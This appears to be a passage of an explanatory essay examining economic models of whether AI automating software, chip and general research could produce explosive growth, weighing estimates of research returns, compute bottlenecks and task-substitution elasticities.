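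The data on chess software is better than the data on other kinds of software. There are 255 measurements of Stockfish's progress, whereas studies of language models often have only a single average growth rate. But Stockfish is an unusual proxy for AI research because it has one narrow task and an exact score, and its progress included a sudden jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The measure of research effort was the number of tests per day, which depends more on available computing power than on the number of researchers. This matters because the network model uses the result to predict what happens when AI workers replace human ones.

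Dividing Stockfish's growth in efficiency, 55 per cent a year, by its growth in tests, 23 per cent, gives an r of about 2.4, nearly three times the estimate from the full statistical model. Division works when both quantities have been growing at steady rates for a long time, which Stockfish's had not. Many estimates for AI labs use the same shortcut because there is no detailed record of progress to fit a model to.

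Ho and Whitfill are cautious about their own figures too. The growth rates they give for OpenAI's staff, computing and algorithms imply an r of only about 0.96. They also point out that neither papers nor a lab's own inputs capture all the research that contributes to progress. For instance, language models rely on residual connections, which pass information past some layers of a network and owe a lot to computer vision research that a count of language papers would leave out. Counting only labs' inputs also leaves out universities. Research inputs have probably grown more slowly in universities than in labs, so a full count would tend to raise the estimate of r.

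The need for compute to run experiments lowers the total. With chips fixed and compute making up two thirds of research effort, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates shrink to a third of their original values and fall below one. That correction would be too severe in the network model, where the supply of chips grows with output and each generation is better than the last. If the compute for experiments grows in step with the rest, the contribution of fully automated software research at an r of 1 falls to 0.6 rather than a third. Adding 5 per cent automation elsewhere then gives 0.93, so on this assumption the paper's headline case is no longer explosive. For explosive growth, AI would have to do slightly more than 6 per cent of the work elsewhere.

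Trammell objects to single-firm models because only so many researchers can usefully work at the same time. The same objection applies to every kind of research in the network. If the number who can usefully work at once grows by 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent growth in the AI workforce, the three research terms shrink by 30 per cent and the headline case falls from 1.33 to 0.94.

### The evidence on chips and productivity

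An error in the factor of 5 for hardware would matter a great deal, but the factor roughly fits the history of computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, but from a very favourable starting point. An 18-fold increase in researchers is only about four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years for forty years, it doubled about 20 times, so each doubling of research effort brought nearly five doublings of density.

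Estimates based on past data may be too high. Forethought reached a value of 4 for chip technology and lowered its odds further because chips may be close to physical limits. Critics cited by Erdil and colleagues also argue that the results for chips depend on what counts as research. If the true factor were 2, AI would have to do 22 per cent of the work in every sector to reach the threshold, rather than 13 per cent. The headline case would still be explosive, but its sum would be only 1.18.

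The evidence for general research is much weaker, but the result hardly depends on it. Erdil and colleagues re-examined the American data for 1948 to 2014 that Bloom and colleagues had used. Productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step over those years, which makes it very hard to separate the effect of more researchers from the growing difficulty of research. The 66 yearly observations contain only about as much information on that question as three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that this measure of research had no effect on productivity. But even if general research contributed nothing, the threshold would rise only from about 13 to 14 per cent.

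### When some tasks stay slow

The condition so far assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. On that assumption, if AI does 20 per cent of the tasks, each 1 per cent of extra AI labour raises the total labour input by 0.2 per cent, no matter how much AI labour there already is, so the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe can't arise.

The difference is large enough that two papers Korinek worked on reach different results. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, AI replaces people in about 27 per cent of all work. If that share applied to research as well, the network condition would give a sum of about 2, far above the threshold. In the Anthropic paper, growth is instead about 15 per cent a year, and faster research contributes hardly anything. The paper uses an elasticity of 0.5 and allows only a few years for new discoveries to build up.

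Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important. As AI labour becomes abundant, each extra AI worker adds less, which they call endogenous dampening. They reply that AI can keep taking over new tasks, and that the explosion still happens if it does so fast enough to offset the dampening.

A single sector shows how fast that has to be. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and suppose the number of people stays fixed and displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. For extra AI labour to keep the same percentage effect, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks, f/(1−f), must grow

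1 − σ

times as fast as the AI workforce.

Suppose AI does 20 per cent of the tasks, σ is 0.5, and every task starts with the same amount of labour. If the AI workforce grows tenfold while its share of tasks stays at 20 per cent, the effect of another 1 per cent of AI labour falls from 0.2 to about 0.02 per cent. To keep the effect at 0.2 per cent, AI's share of tasks would have to rise to 44 per cent. A second tenfold increase would require a share of 71 per cent, and a third tenfold increase would require 89 per cent. In an explosion, each tenfold increase takes less time than the one before, so automation has to keep speeding up.

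This requirement is hard to meet. GATE assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 percentage points to the automation share. At GATE's elasticity of 0.61, the share would have to rise by 18 points for the first tenfold increase in the AI workforce and by 22 for the next. If training compute grew in step with the workforce, automation would rise somewhat too slowly. The explosion could still continue for a while if the sum had started well above one, but it would be weakening.

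Davidson and colleagues also find that the explosion must end if some essential task always needs a person, because the ratio f/(1−f) then has a ceiling. If people keep 5 per cent of the tasks for ever, the ratio can't exceed 19. In the example it starts at 0.25, so it can still rise 76-fold, which is enough to offset a 5,800-fold increase in the AI workforce. After that, each addition to the workforce has less effect than the last. The equations therefore don't reach a singularity, but they still allow an enormous acceleration before the explosion ends.

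The task's place in the economy also matters. If the task is teaching or care, the production term in the sum eventually shrinks towards zero, but AI could still do all software research and a growing share of chip research. The software and chip terms could add up to more than one even without the production term.
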